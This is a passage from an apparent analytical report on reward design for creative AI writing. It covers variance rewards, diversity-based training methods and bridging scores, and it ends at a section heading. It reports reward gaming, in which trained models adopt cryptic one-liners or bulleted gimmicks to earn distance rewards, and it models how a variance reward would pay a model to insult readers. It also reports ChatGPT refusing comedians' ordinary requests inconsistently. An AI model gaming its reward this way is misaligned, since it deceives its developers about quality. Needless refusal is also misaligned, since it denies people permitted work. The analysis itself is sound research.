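The reward model HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the painting scored more than two standard deviations below their average. About 10,000 real artworks from an existing dataset also scored well below AI images, and some reward models scored them below images from early, crude generators.

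This result is weaker evidence about gloom or ugliness than it looks. Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, a brightly coloured seaside scene, scored only 1.73, and a flower study by Renoir scored 8.44. Few people would find either painting disturbing. The reward models were trained mainly on photographs and AI images, so they may just score paintings badly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap but reply that the cause makes no difference to the harm, because a generator trained on these scores will avoid the styles that score badly. That is a fair reply about style, but it doesn't show that the reward models score art lower for being divisive.

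Guo and colleagues ask developers for four changes:

- reward systems that value a range of styles, including deliberately unattractive ones
- a control that lets users weaken the pull towards conventional beauty or switch it off
- more varied training data and a more varied group of people to judge it
- openness about what the training favours

None of these would reward a model for splitting its audience. Guo and colleagues note that HPSv3's developers measured the variance of people's preferences as well as the mean, and they complain that the model still aims at a general preference. They want the model to serve the individual user who asked for something unusual. A variance reward would change what a model does for everybody, including people who never asked for anything disturbing. Their study also leaves out unsafe content, which they define as material that directly harms, targets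 or endangers people. It supports freedom to be ugly, sad or critical, but bears much less on freedom to insult.

### What comedians wanted from language models

Comedians deal with offence more directly. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed it in groups. They gave the models an average of 54.6 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre.

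Most of them found the material poor. One called it "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Several said they had to supply the funny parts themselves, and more prompting did not make the jokes less generic. One blamed the attempt to please everyone and predicted that something made to fit everybody would be "nobody's favorite thing".

Participants also complained about refusals. ChatGPT refused to write a comic monologue about Asian women for one participant, replying that it was committed to a respectful and inclusive environment. Another participant then asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. A comedian who wrote dark material said the model stopped helping because it seemed to think they were suicidal. Some participants said they would rather see the offensive drafts and make the cuts themselves, since deciding what goes too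 far is part of a comedian's job.

A variance reward would address only the first complaint. It changes which jokes a model tends to write, but when a model refuses, the panel has no joke to rate. Removing needless refusals is a separate change, and a developer could make either one without the other.

Mirowski and colleagues separate harmful speech from language that only seems offensive out of context. A drag performer's insults or a reclaimed slur can be a way for a minority to resist hostility. Satire can "punch up" at the powerful, while other jokes "punch down" and silence people. The same words may do either, depending on who says them, to whom, and where. A panel's ratings don't record this context. A joke by a minority about a majority could split a mixed panel the same way as a joke by the majority about a minority, and both would then earn the same bonus.

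The researchers raise a further difficulty for AI comedy. Audiences may let comedians use offensive language because the comedians belong to the group they joke about and answer for what they say on stage. A language model can't belong to that group, and one participant said the model had no idea how to punch up or down because "it had no perspective". Audiences might therefore react differently to a successful offensive joke if a model repeated it word for word.

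Mirowski and colleagues prefer to train models on feedback from a particular community, such as the audience a comedian writes for. That is still a mean-preference reward, but with a narrower panel. In the earlier example, a reward model trained only on story D's three devoted readers would give the story a 10, whether or not anyone else hated it. So the remark about "nobody's favorite thing" is an argument against averaging over everyone, and it gives no reason to reward hostility.

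The evidence has limits. All 20 comedians already used AI in their work, and the researchers found some of them through their own network. The researchers expected this group to judge the models more kindly than other comedians would, which makes the poor marks more convincing. But they had also predicted the complaints about blandness and censorship, and they asked about related problems in the discussions. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's.

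Later research has mostly tested the models themselves. Dogra and colleagues found that automatic scorers rate toxic and stereotyped jokes as funnier, which suggests that loosening the limits could produce gratuitous offence as easily as satire. In *Not All Jokes Land* (2025), several models sorted workplace jokes into four grades from wholesome to offensive and did poorly at identifying the offensive ones. *HumorRank* (2026), a ranking of models by how funny they are, warns that the boundary between humour and offence depends heavily on audience and setting, and that automatic judges trained mainly on Western text may underrate other communities' humour. These results support the comedians' point about context but don't show that a less cautious model would be funnier. No newer study seems to have tried current models on professional comedians.

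### Whether a work can be better because it is immoral

The comedians mostly argue that good comedy needs room to offend. The philosopher Matthew Kieran goes further in *Revealing Art* (2005), arguing that a moral defect can sometimes make a work of art better. His main example is the painter Francis Bacon, whose *Three Studies for Figures at the Base of a Crucifixion* shows three half-animal creatures, two of them with gaping mouths. Kieran thinks Bacon presents human beings as diseased meat, without finer feelings or hope, and that we ought to reject this view as false and morally harmful. He also thinks Bacon's best paintings are among the best of their time.

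His explanation is that people learn by experience, and that understanding what is good requires some experience of what is bad. Knowing that some people enjoy violence is different from discovering that you could enjoy it too, and art lets you discover this without anyone getting hurt. A viewer who is drawn into Bacon's vision learns how a person could come to see humanity that way, which a kinder painting would not teach. The work's value therefore comes from the part of it that we should reject.

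Kieran adds a case where morally admirable content makes a picture worse. Norman Rockwell's *Freedom from Fear* (1943) shows parents tucking in their sleeping children while the father holds a newspaper that reports the bombing of London. Kieran thinks the painting suffers because nobody could object to its sentiment, so it gets an easy response and teaches nothing. His objection closely resembles Klinge and colleagues' complaint that AI stories are kitsch.

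Berys Gaut, another philosopher of art, defends the opposite position, which he calls ethicism. It holds that when a work expresses an unethical attitude, the work is worse as art to that extent. The central argument runs as follows:

1. An artist designs a work to draw certain responses from its audience, such as laughter or pity.
2. If a response would be unethical, the audience has a reason not to give it.
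3. When the audience has a reason to withhold the response that the artist wanted, the work has failed at something it set out to do.
4. The responses that a work seeks are part of its aesthetic character, so this is an aesthetic failure.

A textbook chapter, *What is the Connection Between Art and Morality?*, gives an example that fits this view. A cartoonist who relies on easy irony at the expense of disadvantaged groups may come to think the cartoons are bad as cartoons, and not only unkind. The words "to that extent" allow for great works with moral flaws. Gaut can agree that Bacon is a great painter, but he has to say Bacon is great despite his view of humanity. Kieran says Bacon is great partly because of it.

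In *Art and Moral Education*, Hamilton (2003) quotes and rejects Gaut's argument. He thinks many people have good reason to resist August Strindberg's view of men and women as enemies in a fight to the death, but that this view gives the plays their energy. He also cites the critic Lionel Trilling, who wrote that the greatness of *Mansfield Park* was "commensurate with its power to offend". Jane Austen's novel is a useful example because it offends modern readers without insult or obscenity, by praising stillness and withdrawal from the world.

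*Fatal Prescription* (2020) raises a more technical objection to the idea that a work "prescribes" a response. The word could mean that a work tries to draw a response to its own fictional events, or that it endorses the same response to real ones. A comic novel might make readers laugh at a fictional murder without suggesting that real murders are funny. The argument needs the first meaning to show that the work has failed as art and the second to show that the response is unethical, so it doesn't apply to a work that does only the first.

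Kieran's position is vulnerable because it depends on people being able to take up an immoral view in imagination and learn from it. *Devil Simulation* argues that we have no reason to think that people can effectively adopt immoral attitudes, that successful stories ask them to, or that doing so would teach them much about morality. Kieran's evidence is largely his own experience of particular works, so a reader who looks at Bacon's paintings and learns nothing has little reason to be persuaded.

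For the design of a reward, though, the two philosophers are closer than they seem. Gaut always counts an unethical attitude as a flaw. Kieran agrees that a moral defect normally makes a work worse, except when the defect deepens our understanding, and he doesn't treat public anger as a sign of that deeper understanding. Marcus Harvey's *Myra*, a portrait of a child murderer made from children's handprints, angered visitors so much that some threw ink and eggs at it. Kieran allows that it may be artistically interesting but doubts that it adds anything to the debate about the murderer. If visitors had rated *Myra*, it would probably have earned a large variance bonus.

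A variance reward could also miss the experience Kieran values. He describes seeing Bacon's figures as a child and feeling horror, revulsion and fascination together. That conflict is within one viewer, and σ measures only differences between viewers. If ten people felt what Kieran felt and each gave the painting a 9, σ would be zero.

### How shock wears off

Even if a shock teaches something, it may not work twice. *Theory of the Avant-Garde* (Bürger, 1984) studies early twentieth-century artists who made provocation part of their programme. In 1917, Marcel Duchamp submitted a signed, mass-produced urinal to an art exhibition. Bürger reads the signature as an attack on the belief that art is the unique creation of an individual. The attack depended on people holding that belief and on galleries defending it. Once museums had accepted such objects as art, an artist who repeated the gesture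 had nothing left to attack. Bürger says that an artist who signs a stove pipe today is adapting to the art market rather than attacking it.

Bürger's second example is Dada, a movement whose performers set out to enrage their audiences and sometimes provoked fistfights. They hoped the shock would make people question how they lived. Bürger doubts that it did, because anger doesn't push people in any particular direction and may only let them display attitudes they already have. He also thinks nothing loses its effect faster than shock. Newspapers told people what to expect, so they arrived ready to be outraged. Bürger calls this "expected shock" and says audiences merely consumed it.

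His argument is a problem for any reward that repeatedly favours shock. With λ at 1, the offensive story C scored 8.0, ahead of the competent story A at 7.0. Suppose that after many similar stories, C's five offended readers are no longer bothered and give it 4, while its five admirers get bored and give it 5. The mean is still 4.5, but σ falls from 3.5 to 0.5, and the total drops to 5.0. A developer who keeps collecting fresh ratings would notice the fall and stop rewarding that kind of story. The model could then recover its bonus by finding a new way to offend, and the cycle would start again. Without fresh ratings, the reward model would keep scoring the old shock highly, as it would a worn-out gimmick.

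In Bürger's account of Dada, audiences knew what was coming and still reacted violently. If readers behave the same way, their ratings could stay divided long after the provocation has become routine. Collecting new ratings would not reveal the problem, because σ would remain high while the work had little effect on anybody.

Defenders of difficult art can also draw on Bürger, who argues that the strangeness of the form remains after the shock has passed, and that people who can't find a meaning in the usual way begin to look at how the artist put the work together. He also cautions against overstating the provocation in Picasso's early collages. Gluing newspaper onto a canvas was provocative, but Picasso mostly fitted the pieces into a careful composition. On this account, the lasting value of such works comes from what the artist built, and a rating collected during the initial outrage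 could easily fail to reflect it.

Bürger was writing about a few European movements, and his claims rest on interpretation rather than measurement. Someone who asks a chatbot for one story also hasn't seen the thousands of others it has written, so the shock might last longer with a scattered audience than it did in a small art world. But the people who rate stories for a developer read many of them, and their reactions would set the reward.

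### The provocations that nobody remembers

People who defend divisive art often appeal to history. Guo and colleagues point out that audiences at first rejected Expressionism, Fauvism and abstract art, which museums now celebrate. Kieran describes how a judge burned some of Egon Schiele's drawings. These examples show that public anger is a poor reason to dismiss a work, but they don't justify rewarding a work for causing it, because they leave out all the works that caused a scandal and were then forgotten.

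Suppose that artists in some period produced 10,000 works, that 40 became classics, and that half of those had caused a scandal. How strongly a scandal indicates quality depends on how many of the 10,000 works caused one.

| Scandalous works | Scandals that became classics | Other works that became classics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.25% | 1% |

In the first row, a scandalous work is about nine times as likely as any other to become a classic, though 98% of scandalous works are still forgotten. In the second row it is equally likely, and in the third it is less likely. The list of 40 classics is the same in every row, so nobody can work out which row is true by studying famous scandals. Someone would have to count the forgotten ones, and no such count seems to exist.

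Gomes (2021), in *Morally Provocative Art*, reviews the main philosophical theories, including ethicism, and finds that they focus on works that rarely or never cause outrage. If she is right, the theories largely neglect the works that a variance reward would be most likely to favour.

Replying to a similar objection about pornography, Kieran concedes that most of it has no artistic merit, but says that the same is true of most watercolours, and nobody concludes that a watercolour can't be great art. That is a good argument against banning a whole category, because a few fine examples are reason enough not to ban it. Rewarding divided reactions needs a stronger defence, because the reward goes to every draft that divides readers. Its results therefore depend on what the typical divisive draft is like, and no later generations of critics discard the failures while a model is being trained.

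## The case for a quality requirement or a different measure

A developer can accept that a variance reward invites provocation and still want a better measure than the average rating. On this view, the problem is σ, which counts hostility as well as delight. The alternatives are to count only the readers who liked a story most, to reward stories for differing from one another, or to write for one reader at a time. Each has its own faults, but the most important question is whether it still rewards a model for provoking readers.

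### Counting only the highest ratings

An upper-tail reward might take the mean of a story's three highest ratings out of ten. In the running example, the competent story A scores 7, the ambitious B 10, the offensive C 8, and D, the offensive story with a devoted faction, 10. Lowering a hostile reader's rating from 3 to 1 doesn't raise the score, so the AI no longer gains by angering readers.

An upper-tail reward doesn't reward offence in itself, but it doesn't penalise it either, and it still rewards offence that a story's fans enjoy. Under a mean-preference reward, the jibe that lowered two of B's ratings from 3 to 1 would lower B's score by 0.4 points. Under an upper-tail reward, it leaves the score unchanged. If a crueller joke moves C's admirers from 8 to 9, C's score rises to 9, however the five readers it insults rate the story.

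The tie between B and D is a bigger problem. With equal scores, training would favour whichever kind the model writes more often, and pandering to a small faction is easier than writing an ambitious story. D doesn't need to be offensive, since three readers who share a political cause might give a 10 to any story that flatters it. A developer could require that a story's admirers usually disagree with each other, as bridging scores do, but that would be another measure.

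If ratings follow a bell curve, the three highest out of ten average about μ + 1.07σ, which is a variance reward with λ at 1.07. A developer who estimated the upper tail from a reward model that predicts only a mean and a variance, like the main one that Zhang and colleagues built, would therefore bring back the old incentive. The upper tail is a separate measure only if the reward model predicts the whole distribution of ratings, for example the share of readers who would give each score. The average of the top three also rises with the size of the panel, to about μ + 2.2σ with 100 readers, so the developer should count a fixed share of readers rather than a fixed number.

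### What a floor would change

One way to break the tie is to add a floor, so that a story earns nothing unless it reaches some minimum. The table compares several rules, and its last column shows the version of B that contains the jibe.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | B with the jibe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the top three ratings | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Same, if the overall mean is at least 5 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
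| Same, if the lowest three average at least 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance, if the overall mean is at least 5 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Mean × standard deviation | 3.3 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 21.4 |

Either floor removes both offensive stories and leaves B in first place, but the last two rows show that a quality requirement doesn't fix a variance reward. B's mean is 1.6 points above the floor of 5, so the model could insult B's five less enthusiastic readers until each gave it a 1, and the mean would still be 5.2. The standard deviation would rise from 2.9 to 4.2. Multiplying the spread by the mean has the same weakness. A quality requirement limits how much the model can provoke readers, but only a different measure would stop rewarding it for doing so.

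Floors would put difficult work at a serious disadvantage. Suppose three readers love a fifth story, E, and rate it 10, while the other seven find it unreadable and rate it 2. Its mean is 4.4, slightly below that of the offensive C, so any floor on the mean that excludes C also excludes E. A floor on the lowest ratings could separate them, because E's lowest three average 2 and C's average 1. But that works only if readers save their 1s for stories that offend them and give 2s to stories that baffle them, and there is no reason to expect them to do that.

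The floor on the lowest ratings is the only rule in the table that penalizes the jibe, but it lets very few people block a story. Two readers who give it a 1 are enough, unless everybody else gives it at least 7. Satire of any group with two members on the panel would rarely get through. Few books like *Mansfield Park*, which Trilling admired for its power to offend, would get through either.

### Rewarding distance instead of disagreement

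Several teams have trained models by rewarding stories that differ from the model's other stories, rather than stories that divide readers. Rewarding difference alone would reward gibberish, so they also require a minimum quality score or multiply the difference score by a quality score. These experiments show what a model does when it is rewarded for difference, but they are only indirect evidence about rewarding divided reactions.

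Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use the gate to pick training examples:

1. The model writes many responses to one prompt, 100 of them in the story experiment.
2. A reward model scores each response.
3. The developer sets a percentage, ρ, of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Responses within ρ of the top go into one pool, and responses within ρ of the bottom go into another.
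4. The method picks the most unusual response from the top pool and the least unusual from the bottom pool. In the best-performing version, "unusual" means that the model itself considered the response improbable.
5. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second.

If the four imaginary stories were scored by their mean ratings and ρ were set at 30%, the top pool would contain A and B and the bottom pool C and D. The method would probably choose B, the less common kind, and train the model away from one of the offensive stories, so provocation would be a disadvantage here. But the quality requirement only compares a model's drafts with each other. If they were all like C and D, C would land in the top pool.

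In the main experiment, the model only had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the word lists were 74.6% more diverse than those of a model trained in the standard way, and their quality scores were 6.4% lower. A separate model then turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, and the gain in diversity shrank. At the same setting, sets of 16 stories contained 814 different words on average, compared with 708 after standard training and 766 before any of this training.

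Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of human answers to creativity tests, such as inventing uses for an object or finishing a sentence. Ordinary preference training would push the model towards the higher-rated answer in every pair. Their method makes the push stronger for some pairs than others, with a weight of

λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

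where all four scores describe the higher-rated answer. Diversity is its average distance in meaning from other good answers to the same prompt. Novelty compares how widely its words range in meaning with how widely those of the other answers do. Surprise is how improbable another language model finds it, and quality is a reward model's score.

Adding the scores together does not enforce a minimum quality, because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. With all the λs at 1, an answer that scores 0.9 for diversity, novelty and surprise but 0.1 for quality gets a weight of 2.8. An answer that scores 0.5 for the first three and 0.9 for quality gets 2.4. Human ratings offer some protection, since people had already preferred the first answer to something else. But *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later used story writing to test a model trained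 with this method, and found that its plots varied more but its average score for relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.09 out of 5.

DARLING, a method from Meta, multiplies instead of adding. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give each draft in a GRPO group the reward

reward = quality × (share of the other drafts that differ from it in meaning)

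A trained classifier decides whether two drafts say essentially the same thing. In one example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the three other jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached a rating of 905 on a creative writing benchmark judged by another language model. The same model trained on quality alone reached 659.

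A close relative, Diversified GRPO, measures difference as a draft's average distance from the others in a numerical map of meaning. Its quality term is a smooth gate:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − T)/τ))

Here r is the reward model's score, T is the threshold, and τ sets how sharply Q rises around the threshold. Q is 0.5 at the threshold and levels off near 1 above it, so further popularity adds little once a story is good enough. If T were 5 and τ were 1 on the ten-point scale, a story scoring 6.5 would get a Q of 0.82 and one scoring 9 would get 0.98.

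### Whether distance pays for provocation

An insulting story is also unusual if the model's other drafts are polite. Suppose the earlier group of seven drafts like A and one like C is scored using mean ratings as a stand-in for quality. If the seven competent stories all have much the same plot, each differs from only one other draft and gets 6.5 × 1/7, or about 0.9. The offensive story differs from all of them and gets the full 4.5, so DARLING would reinforce it strongly. If the seven competent stories had different plots, each would get 6.5 and the offensive story would score lowest. A distance reward therefore favors provocation when a model's polite writing is repetitive, and Jiang and colleagues found that current models are repetitive.

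Unlike a variance reward, a distance reward for offensive stories shrinks as they become more common. If the model could write only these two kinds of story, and each kind counted as a single idea, the two kinds would earn equal rewards when about 41% of drafts were offensive. A strict quality floor of 5 would reduce that share to zero. In this example, the floor keeps offensive stories out, and the distance measure only limits their share if the floor fails.

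Some distance measures would give a high score to a model that writes only two sorts of story, one polite and one offensive, though most people would see little variety in that. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with travel advice. A model rewarded for the average distance between its answers mostly recommended two cities, because two clusters that are far apart already give a high average. They propose measuring the volume that the answers span in the map of meaning. For two answers, the squared volume is 1 − s², where s is their similarity, so it falls to zero when they match. In a larger set, two identical answers reduce the whole volume to zero, however far away the others are. A model rewarded for this volume recommended many more cities.

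Nobody has measured whether these methods make models more offensive. The main results for Diverse Preference Optimization and DARLING cover quality and variety but not offence or toxicity, and Lanchantin and colleagues write that they expect no significant social implications. Ismayilzada and colleagues report that their models seemed more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to requests that didn't ask for any, but they did not count how often. Their data included answers to tests of "malevolent creativity", which ask people for harmful ideas, so these examples may have caused the problem rather than the reward for novelty. They also kept only answers whose raters fully agreed on a creativity score, so disagreement among readers did not cause any increase in toxicity.

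### Training a model to give hints

The newest of these methods tries to avoid a problem that affects every reward for novelty. Rewarding an original story makes the model write more stories like it, and they soon stop being original. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) call this the creative paradox, and they respond by training a model that gives hints instead of the model that writes:

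1. A priming model reads the user's request and writes a short note on how to approach it. For a request to describe a time traveller's first impression, one note suggested choosing a single object that shouldn't exist in that era.
2. A second model, which never changes during training, reads the request and the note and writes eight answers.
3. The reward multiplies the quality of the answers, their distance from what the second model would normally write, and their distance from one another. Further factors check that the note is specific, coherent and unlike other notes.
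4. GRPO updates only the priming model.

Albalak and colleagues tested the system on 100 open-ended requests, with 64 answers to each. They discarded any answer that another language model rated below the original model's average for that request, and any that was too similar to one of 64 answers from the original model. They then counted the different ideas that remained. When all three methods were trained with a reward for distance from the original model, creative priming left 22.8 ideas per request, compared with 16.4 for DARLING and 7.6 for Diversified GRPO. Without that reward, the figures were 16.1, 1.8 and 6.0, respectively.

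The same experiment shows what models do to earn a distance reward.

| Model | Novel, good and distinct answers | Quality out of 100 | Average length in tokens | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not applicable | 90.5 | 261 | 43% |
| Diversified GRPO | 7.6 | 77.3 | 23 | under 1% |
| DARLING | 16.4 | 88.4 | 410 | 86% |
| Creative priming | 22.8 | 85.7 | 141 | 8% |

Diversified GRPO learned to answer in a single cryptic line, and DARLING learned to produce long bulleted analyses. Both styles are gimmicks that score well on distance because they are far from the original model's ordinary paragraphs. A stronger gate, made by squaring the quality term in Diversified GRPO, did not help and left the average quality at 78.2, still far below the original model. With more drafts per request, the number of good, novel and distinct answers rose to 15.3 at 32 drafts in a group,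 then fell to 9.7 at 64. Li and colleagues had already seen a cruder version of these gimmicks. When they rewarded unusual word sequences in maths problems, the model switched languages or wrote reflections on how hard the problem was.

Creative priming changed the style least, measured by the frequency of common words like "the" and "of", which suggests that more of its variety lay in the ideas. The quality of those ideas is less clear because no human readers took part. The AI judge gave 91 out of 100 to a joke about someone who tries to paint a wall and paints their own face instead. Many of the requests, such as naming a martial arts fighter or telling a dad joke, were also closer to small talk than to literature.

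Nothing in this design stops provocation from being rewarded. The judge scored coherence, clarity and surprise, among other things, but had no criterion for offence, so an offensive answer could count as novel and good. However, the writing model keeps its original training, including whatever taught it to avoid insults, and removing the priming model would restore its old behaviour. That makes creative priming a safer way to experiment with unusual rewards than training the writing model directly.

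### Whether the gate brings the blandness back

All of these gates rely on a quality score, which usually comes from a reward model trained on ordinary preferences. This is the same mean-preference reward that critics blamed for bland writing. If the reward model underrates difficult stories, the gate will exclude them before their originality can count. The image reward model, for example, scored *The Scream* far below ordinary AI pictures, so it would be a very poor gate for painting.

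Some evidence suggests that preference training narrows fiction. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one family of models from text prediction through three later stages of training, and found that the later training compressed the range of themes, emotions and styles in their stories. That is the effect of maximising preference rewards. A quality gate only requires a story to be good enough, so it should do less damage.

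How much smaller depends on the form of the gate. DARLING multiplies by the raw quality score, so the more popular of two equally unusual stories always earns more. With the smooth gate of Diversified GRPO, popularity above the threshold makes almost no difference. Under the settings used earlier, a story with a mean of 9 would earn only about 20% more than the competent story A. But the difficult story E, with a mean of 4.4, would get 0.35, less than half of A's 0.82. The gate reduces the reward only slightly for stories that most readers find acceptable, but sharply for those that a majority dislikes, and divisive work tends to be in the second group.

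Ismayilzada and colleagues asked people to compare sentence completions for creativity, and the version that left out the quality score did slightly better than the version that included it. The test was small, with 320 comparisons spread over many pairs of models. Albalak and colleagues replaced their usual check on the notes, which gives credit for good qualities, with one that only deducts points for faults. Without a reward for distance from the original model, the notes became safer and the number of good, novel and distinct answers fell from 16.1 to 10.4. With that reward, the change made almost no difference. So a check that only penalizes faults can make a model bland, and a strong enough reward for difference can offset this.

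A poor gate can also let in work it should keep out. A gate built from the story reward model that Baldo and colleagues used would let in gimmicks, and one built from the humour scorers that Dogra and colleagues tested would let in toxic jokes. A gate matters most for divisive answers, and Jiang and colleagues found that reward models are least reliable on those.

Training can add variety without rewarding difference. Sahu and colleagues had two versions of a model write training examples together. The version from before instruction and preference training supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and the later version supplied the rest. They then taught a single model to imitate the mixture and to mark for itself the passages where it should write more freely. People found its stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of comparisons. The method doesn't reward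 novelty, so a model can't raise its score by shocking readers. However, relevance to the prompt fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5 on the one Llama model they tested. The earlier version of a model has also had less training in what to avoid, so it may bring back some offensive habits. The tests measured creativity and quality, not offensiveness.

### Writing for one reader at a time

A more radical alternative is to drop the shared panel and have the reward model predict how much a particular reader will like a story, using information such as that person's past ratings. If people really have different tastes, no average of their ratings describes anyone's taste, and a story written for the average may suit nobody very well. Replacing the crowd with professional editors only changes whose tastes are averaged. If the reward is instead r(story, reader), it doesn't depend on how other people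 would react, so it no longer includes σ.

Averaging does more harm the harder a developer optimises. Suppose one reader's taste has a correlation of 0.7 with the average taste, and that both follow a bell curve. If a developer generates 10,000 stories and picks the one the average reader would like best, it will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean for the average reader, but only about 2.7 above for this reader. Choosing by this reader's own taste would do equally well for them with fewer than 200 stories.

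Personal rewards remove most of the incentive to provoke. D would go to its three devoted readers, and the seven people who hated it would never see it, so angering them would not raise its score. The exception is a reader who enjoys contempt for other people, because a personal reward would produce as much contempt as that reader wanted. The offended readers would also no longer be on the panel to lower the score, as they are under a mean-preference reward.

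The main objection is that such a model could learn to flatter. A reward based on what somebody already likes favours stories that confirm their opinions and repeat their favourite devices. Kieran thought Norman Rockwell's painting too easy to like, and a personal reward could give each user stories with the same fault. Some of the readers who gave B a 4 might have come to admire it after a second reading or an argument with a friend. A model that predicts their first reaction would stop showing them stories like B.

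Defenders can reply that the kind of rating causes the flattery, and that asking readers a month later which stories they still think about would reward different work. A regular reader would also notice a repeated twist ending that a panel seeing each story once would miss. But delayed ratings are slow to collect, and personal rewards already need many ratings from each person.

It is also uncertain how much individual taste there is to learn. General readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* agreed with one another about writing quality barely more than chance would predict. They may have had strong but different tastes, or many of them might have answered differently the next day. A personal reward helps only in the first case. Before building one, developers could test which explanation is right by asking the same people to judge the same stories twice.

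## The case for separating kinds of disagreement

A variance reward gives the same score to a story that half the panel finds too dense as to one that mocks half the panel's politics. Researchers who design ranking systems for social media can tell such splits apart by looking at who disagrees as well as how much. A developer could use the same method to reward a story for dividing readers over its style, but not for setting political or social groups against each other.

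### Approval from people who usually disagree

The method grew out of concern about political hostility online. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that feeds that rank posts by clicks and replies can favour divisive material. They propose bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that seem likely to build understanding and trust between opposed groups. One sign of such a post is diverse approval, or approval from people who would normally disagree with each other. A bridging score measures this approval.

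Shared approval is different from majority approval. Suppose eight of ten readers belong to one political camp, the other two belong to another, and a story flatters the larger camp. The eight give the story 9 and the two give it 3. The mean score is 7.8, but it would be 6 if the two camps counted equally.

Ovadya and Thorburn also describe a cruder measure, which counts an item as bridging if its ratings don't cluster at both ends of the scale. This is roughly the opposite of a variance reward, and it can't distinguish a dispute about prose from one about politics either.

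### The Community Notes formula

The best-documented bridging score belongs to Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, explain how it chooses which notes to publish. The algorithm predicts every rating as a sum of four terms:

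rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's shared appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The overall average is how readily people in general rate notes as helpful.
- Leniency is how much more or less generous this rater is than other people.
- Shared appeal is the helpfulness that remains after the formula has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. A note needs a value of at least 0.40 for publication.
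- The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions come close to the real ratings, which are 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. As a result, it assigns similar viewpoints to raters who judge the same notes alike.

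Suppose the overall average is 0.5 and two raters each have a leniency of 0.1, but one has a viewpoint of 0.6 and the other −0.6. A partisan note with a shared appeal of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5 gets a predicted rating of 1.0 from the first rater and 0.4 from the second. The viewpoint term accounts for the whole difference. A second note with a shared appeal of 0.4 and a viewpoint of zero gets a predicted rating of 1.0 from both. The first rater's predicted rating is the same for both notes, but only the second note qualifies for publication.

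The algorithm also penalises large numbers, and it penalises shared appeal five times as heavily as viewpoint. It therefore explains as much as it can by viewpoint first. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for that support. Shared appeal rises only when raters with different viewpoints find the note helpful.

Wojcik and colleagues tested this kind of algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note it chose were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84% of raters to approve, the figure was 22%. Republicans and Democrats both found the algorithm's choices more helpful than the earlier rule's. This is good evidence that the method finds notes with wide appeal, but the study did not test it on literature.

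### Two stories with the same ratings

The published method scores fact-checks and places everyone on one axis. The example below extends it to fiction and adds a second axis, for taste. Eight readers, two of each kind, read two new stories, F and G.

| Readers | Story F | Story G |
|---|---|---|
| Share the story's politics, like difficult prose | 10 | 10 |
| Share its politics, dislike difficult prose | 8 | 4 |
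| Oppose its politics, like difficult prose | 4 | 8 |
| Oppose its politics, dislike difficult prose | 2 | 2 |

Both stories have a mean of 6 and a variance of 10, so a variance reward can't tell them apart. With λ at 1, each scores 9.2. To separate them, give each reader +1 or −1 for politics and +1 or −1 for taste. The ratings then follow exactly from

rating = 6 + (reader's politics × story's politics) + (reader's taste × story's difficulty)

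where F has 3 for politics and 1 for difficulty, and G has 1 for politics and 3 for difficulty. Since politics and taste are unrelated in this panel, the variance is the sum of the two squares, 9 + 1 for F and 1 + 9 for G. Politics explains 90% of the disagreement over F and 10% of the disagreement over G.

A selective reward would add only the part of the disagreement that comes from taste, so F and G would each score 6 + λ × difficulty. With λ at 1, F scores 7, with no credit for angering its political opponents, and G scores 9. The competent story A, with a mean of 6.5 and a spread of 0.5, could score at most 7.

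When λ is 1, the selective reward equals the average rating from readers who like difficult prose, which is 7 for F and 9 for G. A developer could get the same result by dropping the other readers from the panel and using an ordinary mean-preference reward. When λ is above 1, the model can again raise its score by making some readers like the writing less. With λ at 2, G scores 12. If the model makes the prose needlessly obscure, and the readers who dislike difficulty lower their ratings from 4 and 2 to 3 and 1, the score rises to 12.5. Separating the axes removes the reward for political provocation, but the model can still gain by lowering the ratings of readers whose taste differs.

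The reward also has to depend on which readers liked the story. If it measured only the size of a split over taste, it would still favour the sentimental story that lay readers liked and critics didn't. The developer therefore has to choose one group of readers and count only its admiration.

### Finding the axes

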